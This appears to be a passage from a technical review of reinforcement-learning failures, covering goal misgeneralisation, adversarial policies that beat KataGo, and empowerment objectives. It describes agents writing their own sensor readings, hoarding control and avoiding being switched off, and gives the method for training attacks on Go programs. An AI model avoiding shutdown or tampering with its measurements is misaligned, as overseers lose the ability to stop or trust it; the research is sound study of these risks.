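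The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a goal that its reward did not specify. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, which scores highly on the reward function, an agent whose goal misgeneralises scores poorly, so a designer who can still measure the reward in the new environment will notice the failure.

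They also trained agents with varying shares of the coins placed at random, then tested them with every coin placed at random and counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end. When 2 per cent of training coins were placed at random, agents made this mistake far less often. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the experiment, read the graph as a fall to about a third. Larger shares reduced the mistake further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

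Counting collected coins can hide an agent's failure to pursue them, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13 per cent of the coins, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected 55.50 per cent. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

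A little variety in training does not always help as much as it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner during training, the agent still headed for the corner in tests. It stopped relying on location only when they made the region quite large.

In a different maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training reward, which never separated colour from shape.

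A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Reward maximisers often seek things that are useful for many ends, but this agent kept seeking keys it had no use for.

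CoinRun also showed that an agent's behaviour may not match even its own estimate of what is valuable. The training method produces both a policy and an estimate of each state's value, which guides the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, where the rewarded coin had usually been, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

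Changing the points for the coin would not have fixed this. When the coin is always at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn the difference. It would need levels where the coin is somewhere else.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how much information is enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. In practice, training stops at a nearly optimal policy, so if it accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this one. If the coin is elsewhere in 90 per cent of later levels, and running to the end earns nothing in those levels, the agent's average return may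 fall as much as 0.9 below the best possible.

The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but it doesn't show that training will find it. In CoinRun, training with 2 per cent unusual levels made a large difference, so the training method did better than the theorem guarantees.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by regret. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

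$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

An adversary picks training levels where the agent's regret is high. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the coin away from the end of the level. If the agent can see each level's layout, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.02 on any later mixture of levels. An adversary that looked only for low returns could pick levels where even the best policy gets a low return, and the agent would learn little from them.

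The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can build, and it requires a correct reward in all of them. In experiments on small grids, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on randomly chosen levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods produced it less often but did not always find a policy with minimal regret.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without any new rewards. Their program compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and reaching the coin. After a person picked the coin, the agent trained further on the new levels and collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. An agent that pursued both goals equally, with no help from a person, collected 65.42 per cent. Some of the gain over the standard agent may come from practice on the new levels, which the standard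 agent didn't have.

### Opponents unlike those in training

Go is a harder test of learning because its reward is about as good as a reward can be. The rules decide who has won, and winning is what the designer wants. The strongest Go programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. By 2022 they were far stronger than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. They trained an adversarial policy, which learns to beat one particular fixed agent by exploiting its weaknesses. They call that agent the victim and train the adversary as follows:

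1. Freeze the victim, so that it no longer learns. The adversary can ask the victim's neural network to evaluate any position but cannot see inside it.
2. Start the adversary with a random network and play it against the victim. Train it only on its own moves, because it has to exploit the victim, not imitate it.
3. When the adversary looks ahead, predict the replies with the victim's network. A program in self-play predicts them with its own network, which would be the wrong opponent model here.
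4. Begin with early, weak versions of the victim. Once the adversary wins often enough, move to later versions and then let the victim search more before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when this could lose it the game, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

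Researchers then trained a new adversary against a version of the Go program KataGo that had been protected from the earlier attack. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the protected version and 97.3 per cent against the ordinary one. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

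The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the very last move. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In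 the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type of network could not recognise large rings.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the victim | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
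| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not make the programs safe. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the victim's training compute to win most games at 512 visits, but it almost never won when the victim searched eight times as much. The attacker from the last round still won 42 per cent of games at a much higher level of search, though it had used 26 per cent of the victim's compute. Training on rings did nothing to prevent the attack without a ring, which made KataGo give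 away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

The newest program attacked in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't carry over directly to the Go programs of 2026. A current program may well beat all of these adversaries, as KataGo learned to beat the original one. To show that it is robust, someone would have to train new adversaries against it using a lot of compute and find that they fail.

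### Why self-play can miss the minimax policy

An adversary could not exploit a policy that achieved the minimax value. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach such a policy. In one version, the agent learns the best response to the average of all its past play. In rock, paper, scissors, its average play then approaches choosing each move a third of the time.

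An agent that responds only to its latest copy may never converge. If the copy plays rock, the agent learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. It beats its previous version every time but gets no closer to the minimax policy. The ring attack creates a similar cycle in Go at the highest level of skill, where some researchers had argued there are fewer cycles because a better player usually beats everyone a worse player can beat. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

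Self-play can also fail without cycles, because it trains a program only on positions from its own games. If the program always misplays a kind of position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000, correcting the mistake would change at most that fraction of results, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent that can steer the game into such positions wins almost every time. CoinRun agents had the same problem with levels that were rare in training and common later.

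This differs from the weakness in Littman's soccer game, where the players moved at the same time and any deterministic policy had a perfect counter. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so a deterministic policy can achieve the minimax value. KataGo loses to adversaries because it misjudges certain positions, not because it is predictable. KataGo's developer suspected that the type of network was the cause, because it may evaluate groups of stones with a local rule that fails for large groups. The vision transformer lost to the same kind of attack, so Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play instead. They suggest that a program may not explore enough if its only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way.

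The reward for winning was already correct, and KataGo's losses to the adversaries counted as losses, so a better reward function would not help. The choice of opponents has to change instead. Wang and colleagues point to methods that train against a varied population of policies, and to methods based on regret, which have beaten professional poker players. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single known attack took little computing power. In their nine-round experiment, the search for new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences, so they recommend work on faster ways to find attacks.

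## How controllability objectives fail without an opponent

KataGo lost because adversaries steered it into positions it misjudged. An agent that maximises its own control can fail without an opponent, even when it predicts the results of its actions perfectly.

### Keeping options and never using them

In the fork example, the agent that maximises empowerment goes right and stays in the room forever. It would stay even if the door were unlocked, because it would have no control on the goal tile. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, since the agent gains empowerment at every step in the room and none on the goal tile.

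The same thing can happen whenever finishing a task uses up options. Suppose a delivery robot can take a parcel to any of ten houses, and its sensor registers where the parcel ends up. While it holds the parcel, it has at least $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of empowerment. Once it has delivered the parcel and can't take it back, it has 0 bits, so a robot that maximizes empowerment keeps the parcel.

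Anthony and colleagues found a milder case in a game based on *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. They removed the puzzle's targets, so the game had no goal. A box blocked the doorway between two rooms. Their program used soft-horizon empowerment to choose two of the 256 possible four-move plans, as in their test with the wall, but this time it looked three or five steps beyond each plan.

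With three further steps, the player pushed the box to one side of the doorway in a little under half of the chosen plans, and into the doorway in about as many. With five further steps, the player left the box where it was and ended up just below it in 92.7 per cent of the plans. From there the player could still move the box either way, which gave 38 possible outcomes, or 5.25 bits. Clearing the doorway at once gave only 31 outcomes, or 4.95 bits.

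The longer horizon made the player less decisive because it included more uses of the box in the count. Each plan covered only four moves, so the experiment doesn't show how long the player would wait. But if the player planned again from the same position with the same horizon, it would make the same comparison and could wait indefinitely.

A very long horizon causes a different problem, because the agent may be able to reach every state from any starting point. In the three-by-three room, every tile has 3.17 bits at four steps, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the centre.

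Anthony and colleagues defend this kind of hesitation as preparation for a goal that the player doesn't know yet. They imagine telling a person to make four moves before an unknown task begins. If the task might require the box on either side of the doorway, it makes sense to stand next to the box and wait. But this defence holds only if something other than empowerment guides the player once the goal is known, because an agent that maximises only empowerment gives the goal no weight even after learning it.

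They also argue that the rules of many games already contain part of the goal. A dead player has no control, so a player that maximises empowerment tries to survive in any game where it can foresee its death. Similarly, a player can no longer move a trapped box, so it has a reason to free the box without being instructed to.

A second box-pushing experiment tested this. Three boxes sat in small traps, and a single wrong push could leave a box stuck permanently. Only 13 of the 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves recovered a box completely. In each of 100 runs, the program chose four sequences.

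| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered as far as possible | 81% | 43% | 69% |
| Recovered to within one step of that | 93% | 53% | 82% |

Box 2 did worst because 14 moves were not enough to get it all the way through its doorway. All three boxes were recovered in 35 per cent of runs. The four sequences were alternatives from the same starting position, so this doesn't mean that one player freed three boxes in a row. The results are still far better than chance, because the sequences led to 229 different end states and a random choice of four would include any particular one less than 2 per cent of the time.

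### Controlling the sensor instead of the world

A designer can give an agent a sensor that registers too little or too much. If the sensor in the box-pushing game registered only the player's position, the boxes would count only as obstacles, and keeping a box movable in two directions would not by itself add to the agent's measured control. A camera can register too much. Suppose the agent in the three-by-three room has one, and a screen in one corner lets it choose among 256 pictures. The agent goes to that corner and stays there because the screen gives it 8 bits of control, while movement from the centre gives only 2.32 bits.

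*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) describes sensors and actuators as bridges between an agent and the world. The agent sets one side of each bridge, such as where a camera points, and the world sets the other, such as whether something blocks the view. An agent may therefore have to change the world before it can observe or control what matters, for example by moving to where it can see a box.

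Control of the world and control of the readings can differ in either direction. Let $A$ be the agent's actions, $X$ the later state of the world and $O$ the later reading. If the actions can affect the reading only by changing the world, then, from a known starting state,

$$I(A; O) \le I(A; X).$$

In that case, the agent's control over its readings can't exceed its control over the world, and may be much smaller if, for example, a blurred camera hides some of the agent's effects.

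The inequality fails if the agent can write its readings directly. Suppose an agent on the goal tile of the fork example can store any number from 0 to 255 in the memory that holds its sensor reading. It then has 8 bits of empowerment, although it can't move or change anything else. The agent is changing the record of its own influence, much as the chess-playing models changed the record of a win by editing the file containing the board.

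Csaky proves that an agent's control over the readings can closely match its control over the world in a designer's tests and still be a poor substitute for it as an objective. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1. If they differ by at most 0.05 for every policy the agent could follow, then the policy that scores best on one measure scores within 0.1 of the best possible on the other. But if they match only for the policies the designer tested, maximising one may lead to a policy where they differ widely, such as writing to the memory.

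Measuring control over the world's actual state would prevent this kind of tampering if the designer had access to that state, but it would not help with the screen, because the screen is part of the world. Csaky's solution is a relevance gate, which gives no value to controlling something unless changing it would help the agent learn a specified hidden fact or affect its task reward.

In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent needs a hidden four-bit code but can also set an unrelated eight-bit variable. An agent that maximises empowerment sets the variable, because that offers more control, and then has to guess the code. It succeeds one time in 16. With the gate, the agent inspects the code and always succeeds. Csaky designed the problem to separate the two methods and calculated the results exactly, so they show only that the failure is possible. A designer also has to specify which hidden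 facts matter to the gate, and avoiding that kind of choice was one of the original reasons for using empowerment.

### Plans that ignore what happens

Open-loop empowerment can be zero even when an agent has control. In the earlier example of a lamp with two buttons and a switch that swaps the colours, suppose that the switch moves to a random position one step from now, a sign then shows the position, and the agent presses a button. The agent has 0 bits of empowerment if it has to choose the button in advance, but 1 bit if it can read the sign first.

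Unstable systems make the error worse because disturbances grow. If every deviation doubles at each step, a one-millimetre push grows to more than a metre after ten steps unless the agent corrects it early.

Tiomkin and colleagues tested whether process empowerment, their version with feedback, could compensate for a preset policy that no longer suited its surroundings. In their Hallway world, this policy sends the agent straight toward the right-hand end, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle is in the way. At each step, a random disturbance moves the agent with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the agent either follows the preset policy or takes the action that most increases its empowerment, each with a set probability.

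Without disturbances, both versions of empowerment guided the agent around the horseshoe-shaped obstacle, since being inside it reduces control. When the chance of a disturbance was 20 per cent or more, open-loop empowerment no longer helped, but process empowerment with the same horizon still did. In a second world, the preset policy drove around a racetrack but steered off it at certain points. Process empowerment kept the agent on the track fairly reliably even with a 25 per cent chance of a disturbance, while open-loop empowerment almost completely failed. Some agents stopped at a local peak of empowerment instead of continuing round the track, so allowing for feedback did not eliminate the failure to commit.

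Process empowerment also takes more computation. An agent with two actions and two possible sensor readings has 16 sequences of four actions, but 32,768 four-step plans that choose each action based on the readings so far. The algorithm needs action probabilities for every possible history rather than a list of every plan, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon. Tiomkin and colleagues also describe how to remove the influence of chance events from their formula, but they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for the corrected version.

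### Control for its own sake

Better sensors and feedback would help an agent measure and keep control, but would not make it use that control well. An agent gains 1 bit of control from a valve that lets either clean or polluted water into a town's supply, and 1 bit from a valve that fills one of two fountains. Nothing in the calculation makes clean water better than polluted water, or the town's supply more important than a fountain.

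People fear that reward maximisers will acquire control. The designer of an agent that maximises only empowerment has made control its goal, so the fear applies to that agent even if, as critics of the power-seeking theorems can object, a count of reward functions doesn't show a particular agent's goal. A reward maximiser also gives up control when it gets enough reward in return, as the agent does when it steps onto the goal tile, but an agent that maximises only empowerment never has a reason to do so.

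An agent that is switched off has 0 bits of empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid this if its calculation covers that possibility. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, describes self-preservation as a benefit of maximising empowerment, because a drop in empowerment can signal that a robot is close to breaking down. Self-preservation is useful for a robot on a narrow bridge but dangerous in a system that people may need to stop.

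Csaky's theory also describes where the objective leads if nothing limits it. An agent's empowerment over some part of the world is highest when it can bring about any possible state of that part, which Csaky calls full authority. The theory gives the memory and range of actions an agent would need to reach full authority, but does not predict that agents will reach it.

A short horizon and a narrow sensor can limit the danger. If a controller looks only half a second ahead and senses only a pendulum's angle and speed, acquiring money or disabling an off-switch would not increase the control it measures. But a designer who wants an agent to fetch keys or free trapped boxes has to give it a longer horizon and a sensor that covers more of the world, which also gives it more reasons to seek control. Empowerment favors no particular goal, which is useful before anyone has chosen one but risky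 when empowerment is a capable agent's only objective.

### Adding empowerment to a reward

A common reply is that empowerment could supplement an ordinary reward, so that the reward determines the goal and empowerment keeps the agent flexible while pursuing it.

Whether this works depends on the weights. In the fork example, suppose the designer adds $\beta$ times one-step empowerment to the reward at every step. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal tile and nothing afterwards, while staying in the centre of the room earns $2.32\beta$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to $23.2\beta$, so the agent reaches the goal only if $\beta$ is below about 0.043. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\beta$ has to be below about 0.0043. A small bonus that an agent can collect forever may outweigh a large reward that it can collect once, just as the points from reappearing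 targets can outweigh the reward for finishing a boat race.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya worked out how to maximise such a mixture in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019). A Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it. Theirs is

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi, q} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left[ \alpha R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \left( \beta \log_2 \frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V^*(s') \right) \right].$$

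The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply to reward and control, respectively. The term $q(a \mid s, s')$ is a guess at which action the agent took, based on the states before and after it. The logarithm is large when the action was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to infer from its result. With the best $q$, the logarithm's average is the mutual information between the action and the next state, so the bonus is the agent's effective empowerment over one step. If $\beta$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, the equation becomes the ordinary reward equation.

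Leibfried and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution for $V^*$ and that repeated updates converge to it. At each update, an inner loop similar to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best $\pi$ and $q$ for the current values.

Using effective empowerment can reduce the points an agent earns. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and the game then ends. The buttons have different results, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the best policy presses the first button two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. It earns 0.67 points on average and 0.92 bits, a total of 1.58. Always pressing the first button would earn 1 point and 0 bits, so the agent gives up a third of the points it could earn to keep its behaviour unpredictable.

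Leibfried and colleagues' second method avoids this by first learning a policy that maximises effective empowerment alone, then adding each state's score under that policy to the reward. Both buttons then get the same bonus, so the agent always presses the one worth a point.

They tested both methods on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to control pendulums and walking robots. Both methods initially learned faster than the standard methods on the three pendulum tasks. The first also sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the second did so for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the first method outperformed two older algorithms, PPO and DDPG, on every task except the hopper. It was not consistently better than a third algorithm, soft actor-critic, and adding the empowerment bonus to soft actor-critic did not always help.

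Leibfried and colleagues suggest that reward and empowerment sometimes conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little control. The early gains fit this explanation, since keeping a pendulum or a robot upright both earns reward and preserves control. Leibfried and colleagues propose changing the balance between the two signals over time, so that empowerment could still help an untrained agent before reward becomes the main signal.

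### Control within a minimum level of reward

Goal-directed empowerment, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani introduced, uses the reward as a constraint. It measures how much control the agent has left if its choices must, on average, achieve a minimum expected return:

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a^n} p(a^n)\, Q(s, a^n) \ge \bar{Q}_s.$$

Here $Q(s, a^n)$ is the expected return from carrying out the sequence $a^n$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the minimum. The calculation is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, except that each pass also multiplies a sequence's probability by $e^{\mu Q(s, a^n)}$, which favours sequences with high returns. The weight $\mu$ determines how high the minimum is. At 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and at very high values only the best routes to the goal remain. The agent then chooses its actions by comparing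 the states it could reach next on a combination of control and return.

In one nine-by-nine grid, the agent lost a point for each step before it reached the goal. With $\mu$ at 0, it had 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment on average, and the corresponding choices scored 1.78 points less than the best route. Both the empowerment and the shortfall in points fell towards 0 as $\mu$ rose. Pursuing a goal reduced control most where there was only one good route, and least where two routes were equally short.

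A designer can't assume that a weight $\mu$ that is safe in one environment will work in another. In a grid with a narrow tunnel and a goal at the edge, an agent with $\mu$ at 0.03 stopped at the tunnel's entrance, and at 0.04 it stopped one tile further in. At 0.17 it reached the goal from every starting point. But in a larger grid, where the calculation covered three steps ahead instead of four, an agent with $\mu$ at 0.03 reached the goal by taking a longer open route around the tunnel.

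Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that the detour helps when goals change unexpectedly. They moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps and compared the flexible agent with one that had taken the shortest route, over 10,000 simulations. The flexible agent did no worse and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support because they counted only the return after the goal moved and left out any return lost on the longer route before that.

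An agent gives up little reward by keeping its options open when the routes to different goals overlap. In another grid, the agent could choose between two goals, one behind tiles with an extra penalty and the other behind tiles where it often slipped. With $\mu$ at 6.7 it accepted the penalty to avoid losing control, and with $\mu$ at 10.2 it crossed the slippery tiles, as a pure reward maximiser would. In both cases it first followed a central corridor towards both goals and chose between them only when it had to.

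Neither way of combining the objectives removes the incentive to acquire control. A reward may already make control useful as a means, and an empowerment bonus adds another reason to seek it. The most cautious combination would use empowerment only to choose between plans with equal expected return. In the fork example, the agent would then always go to the goal tile. But if two routes to a goal were equally fast and one passed a master key, the agent would choose that route and take the key, even if it had no use for it.

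## Keeping control when other agents interfere

An agent alone in a room can calculate its empowerment from the rules of the room. When a second agent can also change the state, those rules give only $P(s' \mid s, a, o)$, the probability of each next state once both agents have acted, where $o$ is the other agent's action. To find out what its own actions do, the agent has to average over what the other agent might do:

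$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_o q(o \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, o).$$

The probabilities $q(o \mid s)$ are the agent's opponent model, and changing them changes its empowerment. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv analyse a case like the earlier lamp with a hidden switch, except that another agent sets the switch. The first agent has 1 bit of control if it knows the other agent's choice, and 0 bits if it expects a random one.

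Belikov draws the general conclusion that unpredictable neighbours lower an agent's empowerment, while neighbours that behave regularly or submissively can leave it high.

### Choosing an opponent model

There are four main options:

- **Random.** The agent assumes that the other agent picks its actions by chance. This requires no knowledge of the other agent, but few real opponents behave this way.
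- **Known.** The agent has the other agent's actual policy, or a good estimate of it. The result is accurate until the other agent changes its behaviour.
- **Equilibrium.** The agent assumes that everyone makes the best response to everyone else. It then needs to know what the others are trying to maximise.
- **Worst case.** The agent assumes whatever behaviour would leave it with the least control.

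An early experiment used a random model. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed two agents that could not overlap on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrapped around, and counted the results of every combination of moves from every starting position. Each agent sensed its own position and between zero and six bits about the other's. When the agents were large enough to collide, their one-step empowerment rose as they sensed more about each other. It also rose, up to a point, as they got larger and blocked each other more.

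The second finding is less surprising given that the calculation treated the starting position as unknown, which kept all the values below 0.02 bits. On a grid that wraps around, an agent that doesn't know where it started learns nothing about its last move from its new position alone, so a collision can add information about that move. An agent that knew its starting position could have up to 2 bits from its four possible moves, and collisions could not raise that maximum.

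### A hunter in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor and can move one tile left, stay, or move one tile right. Its sensor reports which tile it is on. If a hunter catches it, the sensor reads "caught" from then on and the agent's actions have no effect.

With no hunter, the agent can choose among three tiles, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Now a hunter starts on the next tile to the right and takes one step towards the agent after each of the agent's moves. The agent stays out of reach for now if it moves left, but is caught if it stays or moves right. With only two possible outcomes, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. After the capture, every action gives the same reading, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

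The values for other hunters depend on how they move:

| Situation | Possible readings | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No hunter | Three tiles | 1.58 bits |
| Hunter that never moves | Two tiles or "caught" | 1.58 bits |
| Hunter that moves left, moves right or stays at random | Two tiles or "caught" | 1.25 bits |
| Hunter that pursues the agent | One tile or "caught" | 1.00 bit |
| After capture | "Caught" | 0 bits |

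The agent has as much empowerment next to a motionless hunter as in an empty corridor, because being caught counts as an outcome it can cause by walking into the hunter. The calculation does not treat being caught as worse than reaching a tile.

The danger appears only when the agent scores the states its actions lead to. Under the usual rule, it compares 0 bits after a capture with 1 bit after moving left, so it flees. This works only if the agent models the hunter correctly. If it wrongly assumes that the hunter never moves, staying and moving left both lead to states with 1.58 bits, so it may stay, and the hunter catches it.

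A long horizon can also remove the agent's reason to flee. If the corridor ends three tiles to the agent's left, the agent can retreat three times before the hunter catches it. An agent that scores the next state by one-step or two-step empowerment runs. With a horizon of three steps or more, every action sequence from the next state ends in capture, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits whether it runs or not. An explicit reward of one point per step survived would still make it run.

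### Guarantees and worst-case capacity

In a two-player zero-sum game, a reward maximiser doesn't have to guess how its opponent will play, because a minimax policy earns at least the minimax value on average against every opponent. MacQueen and Wright point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that two-player constant-sum games are a special case in which self-play has this kind of guarantee if it reaches an equilibrium. Training may not reach one, as KataGo's losses showed.

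Designers of robot controllers approximate the same idea by training one program to do a task and another, the adversary, to disturb it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the controller, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) tested its finished controller by freezing it and training a new adversary against it, much as Littman did with his soccer players.

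Empowerment in its usual form offers no such guarantee. The calculation finds the best action probabilities while it holds the other agent's behaviour fixed. If the other agent behaves differently, the true value may be as low as 0, as in the lamp example. To get a guarantee, one can replace the opponent model with a minimisation:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{worst}}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} \min_{q} I_q(A^n; S_n \mid s).$$

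The agent chooses its action probabilities $p$, and the opponent chooses the policy $q$ that minimizes how much the agent's actions influence its later sensor reading.

Information theorists have studied this quantity as the capacity of a channel that a jammer is trying to disrupt. In *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information*, Pereg and Steinberg (2017) credit Blackwell and colleagues with the basic theorem, in which the order of the maximum and the minimum does not affect the result. The order does not matter because mutual information is concave in the sender's probabilities and convex in the jammer's, a property that *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) uses in a proof.

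The value depends on what the opponent can see and how often it can change its choice. Suppose an agent and an opponent each enter 0 or 1, and the agent's sensor shows only the sum.

- If the opponent chooses once and keeps that number for a long series of rounds, the agent can work out the number and then has 1 bit of control per round. Jose and Kulkarni (2018), in *Shannon meets von Neumann*, analyse jammers that are restricted in this way.
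- If the opponent chooses again each round without seeing the agent's number, it does the most damage by entering 0 and 1 equally often. Half the time the sum is then 1, which reveals nothing about the agent's choice, so the agent has 0.5 bits.
- If the opponent sees the agent's number first, it can enter the other number every time. The sum is always 1, and the agent has 0 bits.

The value of 0.5 bits also assumes that the sender and receiver share random choices that the jammer can't predict. Pereg and Steinberg explain that without these shared choices, the capacity drops to zero when the jammer can imitate the sender so well that the receiver can't tell which of them sent the message. An agent that observes the effects of its own actions is both sender and receiver, so it could keep the random choices secret in its memory.

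Worst-case capacity can be far too pessimistic. In the lamp example it is 0 bits because the other agent could set the switch at random, even if that agent never touches it. If an opponent could cancel the agent's influence everywhere, every state would score 0 and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

A positive worst-case capacity also doesn't guarantee any particular result. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* deals instead with the probability that a player can reach a given target whatever the opponent does. In the sum example, an opponent that always enters 0 makes a sum of 2 impossible, so the guaranteed probability of reaching 2 is zero, even though the agent's worst-case capacity is 0.5 bits.

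Some agents try to reduce another agent's control, such as the game characters in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018). The maze, pendulum and flock experiments described below all use other opponent models.

POWER has a similar history. Turner first considered a version in which everyone else works against whatever goal the agent has, then decided that this wasn't quite right. Working under Turner's supervision, Stavrianos instead fixed the other players' strategies in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A player's POWER is then the best reward it could get against those strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

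Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock, paper, scissors the constant is 0. If both players always play rock, each could win every game by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both players use each move a third of the time, each has a POWER of 0. A player who improves gives the opponent fewer mistakes to exploit, but doesn't gain POWER.

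### Ghosts in a maze

Anthony and colleagues tested empowerment with a known opponent model in a game based on *Pac-Man*. They removed the pills and the score, leaving a player and three ghosts in a maze. They measured how many steps the player survived, though the program had no instruction to survive.

After each of the player's moves, the ghosts moved one at a time, each following the shortest path to the player. A ghost treated any route with another ghost on it as eight steps longer, so the ghosts tended to approach from different sides. If several routes were equally short, the ghost picked one at random. The researchers used three ghosts because, with a fourth, the player usually died too soon for them to compare settings. Once caught, the player could still observe the game but could no longer move, so its empowerment fell to 0 without any special rule for death.

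The program had access to the ghosts' algorithm and sampled four possible futures for each of the player's moves. As in the box-pushing games, it used soft-horizon empowerment, this time to choose sequences of one to four moves ($n$) with a second horizon of zero to four further steps ($m$). Anthony and colleagues tested all 20 combinations of $n$ and $m$, running 100 games from each of three starting positions, for a total of 6,000 games.

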